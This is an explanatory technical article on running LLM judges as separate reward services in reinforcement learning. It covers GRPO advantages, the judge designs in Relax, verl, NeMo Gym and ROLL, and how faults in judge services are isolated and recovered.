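# LLM judges run as separate services to supply rewards in reinforcement learning

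## How an LLM judge turns a model's answers into rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives that answer a number, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number is called the reward. "Rollout" can mean either the phase in which the policy writes answers or a single answer written in that phase.

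The reward is the only information the training software has about which answers were good. A few lines of code can supply the reward for a sum, but not for a letter of complaint or an explanation of a blood test. For those, developers use a second language model, an LLM judge, to read and assess the answer. When the training software converts the judge's written verdict into a reward, the judge is called a generative reward model, or GenRM.

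### One training step

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. In each training step, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight. A scorer then gives each answer a reward, and the software calculates the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

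Last comes the update. The software takes each token (a word or word fragment) of each answer and forms the ratio $\rho$ of the probability that the updated policy gives the token to the probability that the policy gave it during the rollout. It then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over tokens and answers, where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability much further than a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ in one go, and a separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. In the basic version every token of an answer carries the same advantage. If one bad sentence cost the answer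 its reward, the good sentences around it go down too.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer should have been. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory but gives the scorer more work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt than older methods because an advantage has meaning only relative to the other answers in the group.

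### Rules, reward models and written verdicts

The scorer that needs the least compute is a program that pulls the final number out of an answer and compares it with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. But it needs a known solution in a form that a program can match, and many ordinary questions don't have one. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, analysed real exam questions and found that only 60.3 percent of the mathematics problems had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share was 45.4 percent across a mix of subjects that included medicine and law.

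Even where a correct answer exists, a rule can fail to recognise it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) worked with problems whose answers are matrices, sets or piecewise functions, which can be written correctly in very different ways. They gathered 168 cases in which the rule-based checker math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. o3 matched the human labels in 94.05 percent of them. Because the figure covers only disagreements, it doesn't measure either checker's overall accuracy, but it is fairly clear evidence for trusting o3 when the two disagree.

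Dialogue and writing tasks often have no set answer for a rule to match. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested models on open-ended chat questions, most of which had no reference answer. They considered a rule-based grader extremely hard to build for such questions and found older word-overlap measures ineffective.

A learned reward model can score these answers. In the usual design, which researchers call discriminative, developers take a language model, fit it with an output layer that produces a single number $r$, and train it on pairs of answers with a known preference. The training assumes that

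$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the preferences pushes the number of the better answer above that of the worse one. The finished model reads an answer and returns a bare number, without reasons.

A GenRM keeps the text output. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a sample verdict in which the answer is helpful but gets a fact wrong, so its reward is 0.3. Writing out the reasons can expose a mistake that a score alone misses. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20 percent off for taking both. The proposed solution missed the word "each" and priced the pair at $8. A discriminative model scored this wrong solution 0.999 out of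 1. The generative model worked through the steps, got $16 for the pair and concluded "No", for an average score of 0.0015. Inventors of a method pick examples that favor it, and the generative model rejected the wrong solution only narrowly on a harder algebra problem in the same paper, scoring it 0.438 against the discriminative model's 0.827.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that generative reward models usually have higher latency than discriminative ones. A generative model that reasons before its verdict has to produce the whole explanation, token by token, before it can return a reward.

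### What the judge reads and what it returns

Developers put the question to a judge in several ways, and each needs its own conversion from text to number.

**Comparison with a reference answer.** Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the reference is "Canberra", and the policy's answer ends with "so the capital is Canberra". The judge replies YES and the software records a reward of 1. In the prompt that Su and colleagues wrote, the judge is given the question, the final step of the solution and the reference. It must reply only YES or NO, and an unclear or incomplete solution counts as NO. They also tried a soft reward equal to the probability the judge assigns to a positive verdict, so a YES with a probability of 0.7 would receive 0.7 instead of 1. In their formula, an output that is neither verdict receives 0. This format is attractive because the judge only has to recognise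 a match, not solve the problem.

The judge can rate a single answer without a reference. Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed notation, so that a program can find the number. A complaint letter that is polite and clear but omits the refund request might get a 6, which the software can rescale to a reward of 0.6. Zheng and colleagues caution that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes. Upgrading the judge during a training run could therefore change the rewards.

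In an example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a trained judge chooses between two answers to a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge reasons that the user asked for two species and picks the shorter answer.

GRPO needs one number for each answer, so a judge's preferences between answers must be converted into rewards. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to do this. The established one compares each answer with a single reference answer from the policy and uses the judge's probability that the new answer is better as the reward. When the judge reasons first, that probability tends to collapse and makes a poor score. The paper's own method compares the answers in a group with each other and rewards each one according to its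 number of wins. Comparing every answer with every other gives 28 pairs in a group of eight. The preferences can also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so the method repeats each comparison, takes the majority, and breaks cycles by discarding the preferences with the least support. A variant needs fewer comparisons because it compares each answer only with a few anchor answers.

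**A rubric.** Here the judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, each with a weight. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of judge formats, give the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. In words, it is the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights. Take a question about treating a minor burn, with these criteria: the answer recommends cool running water (weight 5), explains when to see a doctor (3), is easy to follow (2), and recommends butter (−4). An answer that meets the first two and nothing else earns 8/10, or 0.8. One that recommends water and then butter earns (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1. Since the negative weight appears only in the numerator, a perfect answer still scores 1, and a bad enough answer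 can fall below zero.

Developers can apply a rubric in several ways. The judge may return true or false for each criterion or a score from 0 to 10. It may write its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. It may assess all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. With separate calls, grading eight answers to one prompt against ten criteria takes 80 calls.

### From rewards to advantages

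Whatever the format, the policy never trains on the raw reward. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and mean $\bar r$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Dividing by $G-1$ makes $s$ the sample standard deviation. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has only "std", which doesn't specify whether to divide by $G$ or $G-1$. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy update, notes that this choice changes the numbers.

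Take eight answers of which the judge accepts four (reward 1) and rejects four (reward 0). The mean is 0.5, so every reward lies 0.5 away from it. The squared distances add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2. Dividing by 7 gives 0.286, whose square root is 0.535, and 0.5/0.535 is 0.94. The accepted answers get an advantage of +0.94 and the rejected ones −0.94. (The population standard deviation, which divides by 8, would give exactly +1 and −1.) The same calculation for other splits:

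| Accepted out of 8 | Mean reward | Sample standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.463 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0 if all share one verdict |

When all eight answers get the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. Su and colleagues set the normalised rewards to zero in that case, and other implementations get the same result by adding a small constant to the divisor. The group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, so the judging is wasted. Coarse verdicts make such ties more likely, which is one reason to prefer ratings or rubrics to a plain yes or no.

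If a judge rates every answer one point too high, the group's mean reward also rises by one point, and the advantages don't change because they depend only on the differences between rewards within the group. With yes-or-no verdicts, however, a lenient judge soon produces ties because it gives a yes to answers of different quality.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same push as a correct one. If it is the only accepted answer in its group, that push is +2.47, the strongest in the table. This is partly because dividing by $s$ enlarges the advantages when rewards vary little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers a proposal to drop the divisor for this reason, and the objection that a rare correct answer on a hard prompt may be exactly what the policy should learn from. A lone accepted answer counts 2.65 times as much as one of four accepted answers with the divisor,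 and would count 1.75 times as much without it (0.875 against 0.5).

### How the judge entered the training loop

Researchers used one model's judgments to reward another before GRPO existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply, and asked it to pick (A) or (B). They used the model's probabilities for the two letters as training labels. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, to which they added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

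Bai and colleagues used these choices to train a separate preference model, a reward model that outputs only a number, and that model scored the policy during reinforcement learning. The judge could therefore finish its work before reinforcement learning began. They also ran into the same problem with probabilities as later work on GenRMs. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by forcing them into the range from 40 to 60 percent. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

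The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng and colleagues, who wanted a cheap substitute for human raters in evaluating chatbots. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the judges they tried tended to favor long answers and whichever answer came first.

Two papers from 2024 trained language models as generative scorers. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer whether a solution is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a fuller version, the model writes out its checking first, and the score is the average over 32 attempts. They used it to pick the best of several finished solutions, which doesn't need to be done quickly. Mahan and colleagues started with a model that could already compare answers when prompted. They had it write out its reasoning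 on pairs of answers with a known preference, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the right choice. In one variant, they also trained it to avoid the reasoning that led to the wrong choice.

When the judge's verdict is used directly as the reward, the policy can't update until the judge has scored each batch of answers. Su and colleagues did this in 2025, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, to score a policy with 7 billion. A judge that large needs a lot of hardware, and there is no particular reason to run it inside the training program.

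A judge service is a generative reward model (GenRM) that runs as its own process, or on its own cluster, and receives scoring requests over a network. The training program sends the prompt and the answer, along with any reference or rubric, and gets back a verdict or a finished reward. The judge can crash, restart or move to a new version while training continues, so the training program must handle rewards that arrive late or not at all.

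## Documentation and code: how the judge runs as a separate service

Relax, an open-source reinforcement learning engine developed by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, has unusually detailed documentation of its judge service. It includes the core of the scoring function, so a reader can trace an answer from the policy to its reward with little guesswork. Documentation shows what the developers intended and code shows what the software does with a given input, but neither measures whether a separate judge speeds up training or improves the policy.

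*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that splits training the policy, generating its answers and judging them into separate services. Each runs as its own deployment on Ray Serve, a library for running models behind a web interface. A controller starts the services and schedules their work, but does none of the computing. The developers separated the roles so that they could restart or enlarge one without disturbing the rest.

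Relax's *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example* uses GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B, on a set of mathematics problems. The judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. It has no extra training as a judge. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, so every problem produces eight separate requests to the judge.

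### One scoring request in Relax

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 60. The reference answer is 12. The policy factorises 60, takes several hundred words to count the combinations, and ends with "Answer: 12".

According to Relax's *Architecture*, reward computation happens inside the rollout manager, after generation and before the software assembles the training batch. The reward function keeps only the text after the last "Answer:" marker, which here is "12". If the marker is missing, the function keeps the last 300 characters of the answer.

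The judge therefore never receives the solution, so a policy that guessed 12, or made two mistakes that cancelled out, earns the same reward as one that counted correctly. This is sensible for a task that is only about matching a final answer, since processing a few characters takes much less compute than processing several thousand tokens. However, the reward also depends on the format of the answer. If the policy hits its token limit in the middle of a calculation, the judge receives 300 characters of unfinished algebra. The 300-character limit applies only when the marker is missing. Otherwise, the judge receives everything the policy writes after its last "Answer:".

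The function next fills in a template with the question, the standard answer and the model's answer. The template ends with "Judgement:", leaving the judge to supply the verdict. The function puts all of this into a single user message and sends it to the judge service's "generate" address over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The function is asynchronous, so the program can send requests for other answers while it waits for this verdict.

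Relax's *GenRM Service API* describes the judge service as passive, since it runs no loop of its own and acts only when a request arrives. It then converts the message into the judge model's chat format, splits it into tokens, and passes it to SGLang, an open-source engine for running language models. The service returns the raw text of SGLang's reply.

The reward function, which runs on the rollout side of the network, contains both the template and the code that converts the judge's text to a number, so the judge service never computes a reward. A developer who wanted ratings from 1 to 10 instead of a match with the reference could rewrite those two pieces without changing the service. To use a different judge model, the user only has to change the model path set when launching the job.

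The judge generates its reply at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how far sampling favors the likeliest token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, which magnifies even a mild preference. A judge that assigns probability 0.9 to "1" and 0.1 to "0" at temperature 1 outputs "1" almost every time at this setting. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, their ratio of 1.5 becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the probability of "1" rises to 0.983.

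The documentation calls the results at this setting deterministic, but they are only nearly so for clear cases and less so for close ones. For example, if eight answers in a group all end in the same expression, their rewards should be equal and contribute nothing to the update. But the judge samples each verdict separately. If its probability of accepting the expression is 0.6 before temperature scaling, it accepts each answer with probability 0.983 at this setting, and the chance that it rejects at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.983⁸, or about 13 percent. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35. A temperature of zero, where the engine always takes the most likely token, would remove this source of noise.

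In the last step, the reward function strips spaces and line breaks from the ends of the judge's reply and compares the rest with the string "1". An exact match scores 1.0. Any other reply scores 0.0, even one such as "Yes" that a person would understand. The function returns the score with the judge's text, and the training software uses the score as the reward for the policy's answer.

The generative reward model in this example is meant to generate a single digit. The settings allow a verdict of up to 1,024 tokens, but if the judge explained itself first, the parser would score every answer 0.0, because an explanation followed by "1" is not the string "1". A judge that outputs only a digit can probably still recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but it can't do the written checking that caught the missed "each" in the streaming-services problem. To restore that checking, a developer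 would have to change both the template and the parser.

### Three layouts on eight GPUs

A judge with 30 billion parameters needs GPUs, and so do the policy's rollout and its training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, sort existing systems into two kinds. In colocated systems, the three stages share all the GPUs and take turns, with the models that aren't in use waiting in ordinary CPU memory. In disaggregated systems each stage has GPUs of its own and they all work at once, which makes the judge standalone. Relax offers two versions of colocation and one layout with reserved GPUs. Its documentation gives these allocations for a machine with eight:

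| Layout | Training | Rollout | Judge | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated, separate GPUs | 8 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Colocated, divided memory | 8 | 8 (0.6 of memory) | 8 (0.3 of memory) | none |
| Fully asynchronous | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The colocated rows add up to more than eight because the same GPUs do different jobs at different times. With separate GPUs, the policy generates answers on four while the judge scores answers on the other four. Once the batch has its rewards, both models release their memory and training uses all eight GPUs. The developers recommend this layout for small judges, such as a 4-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Another setting determines how many GPUs each copy of the judge uses, so the same four can hold one copy spread across all of them or four independent copies.

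In the layout with divided memory, the policy and the judge both occupy all eight GPUs during the rollout phase. The rollout engine gets 0.6 of each GPU's memory, the judge gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is for temporary data. On GPUs with 80 GB, that comes to 48, 24 and 8 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter judge take up about 60 GB, which doesn't fit in its 24 GB share of a single GPU. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, the weights take up 7.5 GB on each, which leaves the judge about 16 GB per GPU for the requests it is processing. The setting divides only memory, so the two models still compete for the same processors whenever both are processing requests.

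For colocated allocations, Relax requires the numbers of rollout and judge GPUs either to add up to the number of training GPUs or each to equal it. A user who asks for four rollout GPUs and two judge GPUs on an eight-GPU machine gets an error at startup, although the hardware could run it.

The fully asynchronous layout divides eight GPUs by role: two for training, three for rollout, one for the judge, one for the reference copy of the policy, and one for recomputing the probabilities that the policy gave to its tokens. The example gives zero weight to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so that copy does not affect the update. Rollout and training run at the same time and exchange data through a queue. As a result, some answers come from a slightly older policy than the one in training, and Relax lets the user cap how many versions old they may be. The judge needs no such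 cap because its weights don't change during the run.

The developers recommend colocation for this example, arguing that colocated judge GPUs help with training when there is nothing to score, whereas a reserved judge GPU sits idle during training. The claim about idle GPUs seems inconsistent with their description of the asynchronous mode, in which rollout continues during training and should keep sending answers to the judge. A better argument is that colocation gives training eight GPUs instead of two, as the table shows. Zhang and colleagues call colocation practical when the GPU budget is limited, even though the asynchronous mode was faster in their timings.

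The documentation is also unclear about what happens when a colocated judge wakes up. Relax's service page first describes this step as loading the model's weights back onto the GPU, but later as resuming only the judge's cache and prepared GPU operations. Moving 60 GB of weights for every batch is more work than restoring a cache, and a team planning a run would have to read the source code or time the step to find out which happens.

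### verl: a router and scoring in a stream

verl, another open-source training library, handles the judge in much the same way but is built for more than one judge server. In January 2026 the verl developers announced that version 0.7 runs reward models as servers, either colocated or standalone. The component in charge is the Reward Loop, which is also verl's default for rule-based rewards.

Ding's *Reward Loop* describes a manager that splits each batch of answers into chunks and sends them to reward workers spread across the cluster's machines. Each worker starts a separate task for every answer in its chunk, and each task runs a user-written reward function. As in Relax, the function for a GenRM builds the prompt, calls the judge over HTTP, and turns the reply into a number.

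The sample function in the documentation differs on each of these points. Its prompt contains the problem and the policy's whole solution but no reference answer, so the judge has to work out whether the solution is right. The judge may write up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, and the parser reads the last paragraph of the reply as an integer. The token limit leaves the judge room to reason before it decides, but its verdicts will vary more between calls than at Relax's temperature of 0.1. The library fixes neither setting, and users can change both by replacing the sample function.

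verl adds a router to the request path. Each judge server registers with the router, and the reward function needs only the router's address, so the operator can configure more servers without changing the reward function. In the October 2025 version of the documentation, Ding explains that verl used SGLang's own router for judges running on SGLang. For judges on vLLM, a rival engine, it sent requests to each server in turn. Rotation evens out the number of requests but not the amount of work. One verdict may take 50 tokens and another 4,000, so a server can receive several long ones in a row while the others are nearly idle.

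Ding had used this arrangement in research before. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a judge with 4 billion parameters as an external service, with several server workers behind a router, to catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A rule first checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. The judge then looks for an error in the reasoning, and if it finds one in a solution with a correct answer, the reward drops from 1 to 0. Wrong answers need no judge call in principle, because the penalty applies only to correct ones. This scheme illustrates why verl allows rules and judges in the same reward function.

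The other addition is streaming, which means scoring each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. Answers in a batch vary widely in length, and a long chain of reasoning can delay the whole batch. With streaming, the judge can score the short answers while the policy is still generating the long ones.

In verl, streaming with a judge works only if the judge is standalone. A colocated judge shares its GPUs with the policy, and verl wakes it only after every answer in the batch is complete. The code turns streaming on only if the reward uses no reward model or the reward model has its own pool of GPUs. Rule-based scoring can therefore always stream. Colocation is the default, so a user who adds a judge and changes nothing else gets no streaming. To turn it on, the user has to enable a separate pool and specify how many machines and GPUs it has.

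Suppose the slowest answer in a batch takes 100 seconds to write and the judge needs 40 seconds to score the whole batch. With a colocated judge, the last reward arrives after 140 seconds plus the time it takes to swap the models. A standalone judge of the same speed could score most of the batch while the slowest answer is still being written, and would finish a few seconds after it. But GPUs reserved for the judge can't generate answers, so with the same total number of GPUs, writing the answers would probably take longer than 100 seconds.

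Streaming can save time by judging some answers while others are still being generated. GRPO still can't calculate an advantage until the last answer in the group has been scored, because the advantage depends on the group's average. Streaming works better with judges that need only one answer at a time, such as those that give a yes-or-no verdict, a rating or a rubric score. A judge that compares answers within a group can't begin until two of them exist, and in a group of eight, seven of the 28 comparisons involve the slowest answer.

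Code from a sister project, verl-omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training*, shows how the streamed scores fit into the training step for models that generate media such as images. The software sends each finished sample to a randomly chosen reward worker and attaches the score to the sample. When the batch reaches the trainer, the trainer skips the colocated scoring step if the scores are already there. The developers note that this can shorten the reward phase in the trainer's timing log. Because the judging has moved into the generation phase, a shorter reward phase doesn't mean that the judge did less work, so the duration of the whole step is the figure to compare.

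Relax uses the word "colocated" for something less restrictive than verl does. In both of its colocated layouts, the policy and the judge are in GPU memory together during rollout, and the scoring function takes one answer at a time, so the judge doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer as it does in verl's colocated mode. Anyone comparing the two libraries needs to check whether the judge takes turns with rollout or only with training.

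### NeMo Gym and ROLL

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library of training environments, calls the judge from the task's environment rather than from the training loop. An environment is the software that gives the policy a task, runs any tools the policy calls, and checks the result. In its tutorial on LLM judges, NVIDIA splits this work between an agent server, which conducts the rollout, and a resources server, which runs the tools and does the checking. When the rollout ends, the resources server runs a function called verify(). If the task needs a judge, verify() calls one, reads its verdict and returns the reward.

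The tutorial's example trains a policy not to refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The judge reads the request and the policy's reply, writes an analysis, and ends with a label for either "complied" or "refused". The reward is 1 for complying, 0 for refusing and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear. The judge runs at a temperature of zero. Its parser takes whichever label appears first in the text. Because the prompt asks for the analysis before the verdict, an analysis that mentions one label and then settles on the other would produce the wrong reward.

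Because each environment has its own verify(), each can use the judge differently. One environment in the library sends parallel requests, one for each rubric item. Another checks whether two answers are equivalent, and can query the judge again with the answers swapped to catch a bias toward whichever comes first. That environment's sample configuration limits simultaneous judge requests to 64.

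The configuration identifies the judge by server name, and that server can be almost anywhere. The tutorial uses OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as both policy and judge, through the same endpoint, so that beginners can try it without a GPU. This is fine for a demonstration because neither model changes. In a real training run, a judge that shared the policy's endpoint would change with every update, so the policy would be grading its own outputs. NVIDIA says production runs typically use a dedicated judge server. Some environments can also send requests to a judge on a separate cluster.

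Alibaba's ROLL library has separate clusters of workers for training the policy, generating answers and scoring them. Workers in the scoring cluster, called the Reward Cluster, can apply a rule, run the policy's code in a sandbox or prompt an LLM judge, and the user decides which GPUs they get. A scheduler tracks each answer and sends it to the Reward Cluster when it is complete, so ROLL, like verl with a standalone judge, can score some answers while the policy is still writing others.

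| System | Who calls the judge | Where the judge runs | When it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax | Reward function in the rollout manager | On GPUs shared with training, or on its own | During the rollout phase, one request per answer |
| verl | Reward worker, through a router | On shared GPUs by default, or on its own | Colocated: after the whole batch. Standalone: after each answer |
| NeMo Gym | The environment's verify() function | On the policy's endpoint, a dedicated server or another cluster | At the end of each rollout |
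| ROLL | Scheduler, through the Reward Cluster | On GPUs that the user assigns | After each answer |

NeMo Gym needs much less setup than Relax. To configure a judge in NeMo Gym, a team must at minimum name a model server and provide the settings for calling it, and the server may be a commercial endpoint that someone else maintains. Relax needs Ray Serve, the data queue and a service that copies the policy's new weights to the rollout engines, and the team has to deploy and monitor all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this worthwhile for runs that last several days, but they concede that a single training script may be more practical for an experiment of a few hundred steps.

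## Fault isolation: which failures a separate judge contains

Reinforcement learning on hundreds of GPUs can run for days, and something usually breaks before it finishes. A GPU runs out of memory, a connection times out, or an inference engine hangs. Zhang and colleagues, who built Relax, call such faults routine at scale. A training system built as one program typically restarts the whole job after any such fault, which can waste hours. With separate services, the operator hopes to restart only the service that failed.

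In *RobustRL*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched the issue trackers of four open-source reinforcement learning libraries for signs of these faults. Of the 1,830 issues they counted for verl, 152 matched keywords for timeouts, 117 for running out of memory and 65 for hung jobs. These counts suggest that timeouts and memory errors are ordinary events, but they can't give a failure rate because they depend on who reports problems.

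### Relax's two tiers of recovery

Each role in Relax has its own resource quota, health checks and failure domain, meaning the set of components that fail together when one of them breaks. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a reward model runs out of memory and its service crashes, but the crash doesn't spread to the other roles.

How Relax recovers depends on which role failed. It can restart a role in place by stopping the broken service, starting a new one on the same GPUs and returning it to the step the old one had reached, while the other roles keep running. This suits roles that hold nothing irreplaceable, such as the service that calculates advantages.

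Relax's more drastic option is a global restart, which shuts down every service, the data queue and Ray itself, then rebuilds them and resumes from the last valid checkpoint. Relax does this when the fault is in policy training, in rollout, or in the service that recomputes the policy's token probabilities. Those roles either hold the authoritative weights or belong to groups of GPUs that communicate directly with one another.

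Relax's *Health Check Manager* restarts all "other roles" in place. Zhang and colleagues don't assign the judge to either tier, but this rule should cover it. Restarting a judge in place makes sense because its weights never change during the run, so a fresh copy is as good as the old one. The paper also describes the judge as a service that "scales, fails, and recovers independently" of the policy's training loop.

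However, this protection depends on health checking, which is off by default. Once any role has restarted three times, Relax treats the system as unstable and restarts everything. If these global restarts exceed a limit (three by default), the job ends. A judge that crashes whenever it receives an unusually long answer could therefore still end the whole run, though more slowly.

It is also unclear how quickly Relax would notice a broken judge. Recovery starts about a second after a service reports an error, or after 120 seconds without a heartbeat, a periodic signal that the service is alive. In the sample code, a role sends error reports and heartbeats from its background loop, but the judge service has no such loop. According to Relax's architecture guide, the wrapper around each service handles heartbeats, so the judge's wrapper may send them. But a wrapper could keep sending heartbeats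 while the inference engine behind it hangs. Relax advises users to check the judge's health address periodically, and a cautious team would automate that check.

### What fault-injection tests have covered

A direct way to test isolation is to break the judge during a run and measure the effect on everything else. None of the experiments in the Relax paper does this. The four in the main text cover learning from several media, speed against verl, the choice between colocated and asynchronous training, and the stability of one type of model. The appendix adds two more training runs and a comparison of number formats. It also says that recovering a single role takes "minutes", but gives no measurement. Relax has a debugging address that makes a service report itself as unhealthy, so a user could test the restart procedure. This is a gentler test than a real crash because the service keeps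 answering requests until Relax stops it.

Chen and colleagues injected faults into their own system, RobustRL, which restarts only the failed role. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, breaking the trainer at a random moment in every ten steps, and compared RobustRL with ByteRobust, an existing system that restarts the whole job. On a mathematics task with the smaller model, RobustRL spent over 80 percent of the time on useful work, compared with about 60 percent for ByteRobust. On a software task with the larger model, RobustRL saved 3.5 to 4.5 hours.

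This is good evidence that restarting one role can beat restarting them all, at least when faults are frequent. Chen and colleagues deliberately set the fault rate higher than a cluster of their size would have, and they found no substantial gain when only 2 percent of steps had a fault. The results also provide little evidence about judges, because the mathematics task used a rule to calculate rewards, and RobustRL groups the work of reward models with training, so a fault in a reward model would restart the trainers.

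The tests on rollout servers apply more closely to a judge service, because both run a language model that answers requests. When one rollout server failed, the others took over its requests and total token output barely changed. Replacing a failed server for the 32-billion-parameter model took 119 seconds: 30 to find a machine, up to 30 to start its software container, 49 to start the inference engine and 10 to fetch the policy's latest weights. A judge has no new weights to fetch, so a similar replacement might take about 109 seconds. During that time, other copies of the judge behind a router can take over the failed copy's requests, but scoring stops if there is only one copy.

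slime, another open-source training library, has documented fault tolerance only for the policy's own rollout servers. As slime's *Fault Tolerance* explains, the library checks each server every 10 seconds, stops any that fails to reply within 5, and restarts it after the current round of rollout. The same schedule wouldn't work for a lone judge. The round can't finish without its scores, so the judge has to come back in the middle.

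### Where the judge is still coupled to training

Running the judge as a separate process doesn't help much if it shares the hardware that fails. In Relax's divided-memory layout, the policy and the judge share GPUs, with a small reserve of memory for temporary data. If the judge's temporary data outgrows that reserve, the rollout engine may crash instead of the judge because it is the next program to request memory. A rollout failure triggers a global restart, so a fault in the judge, the role with the least disruptive recovery, can lead to the most disruptive one. Chen and colleagues also warn that a memory error in one role may come from a leak in another role on the same machine.

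Reserving GPUs for the judge prevents competition for GPU memory, but the judge may still share a machine with the other roles. Relax's asynchronous example puts the judge on one of eight GPUs in a single computer, so if that computer loses power, every role stops. To contain a machine failure, the operator has to put the judge on a different machine.

A failed request to the judge can also disrupt the service that sent it. Relax's *Rollout Service API* places reward computation inside the rollout service's background loop, and the sample scoring function doesn't catch failed requests to the judge. Unless the client or the rollout manager catches the error, it reaches the rollout service, and Relax may treat it as a rollout failure and restart everything. A team that relies on isolation should test this path first, by stopping the judge during a short run.

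Even if the judge's crash doesn't spread, training still needs the missing scores. An asynchronous system can keep training on the scored batches in its queue, but then it has to wait. Suppose a training step takes two minutes and one scored batch is ready when the judge fails. A one-minute outage may cause no delay, while a ten-minute outage leaves the trainer idle for at least eight minutes. A colocated system stalls sooner because it can't begin the update until the judge has finished the batch. In verl, each reward worker waits for all the answers in its share of the batch, so one request that hangs delays the rest.

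Waiting for a failed judge to recover is still much better than throwing away finished answers, because some take a long time to regenerate. In Chen and colleagues' software task, half of the rollouts finished within 33 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 1,050 seconds. RobustRL stores finished answers outside the rollout machines so that a restart doesn't lose them. The same precaution would let a recovered judge score the stored answers without the policy having to generate them again.

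### How a fault turns into a score of zero

Training software can also avoid the wait by filling in a score, usually zero, which turns the fault into a training signal.

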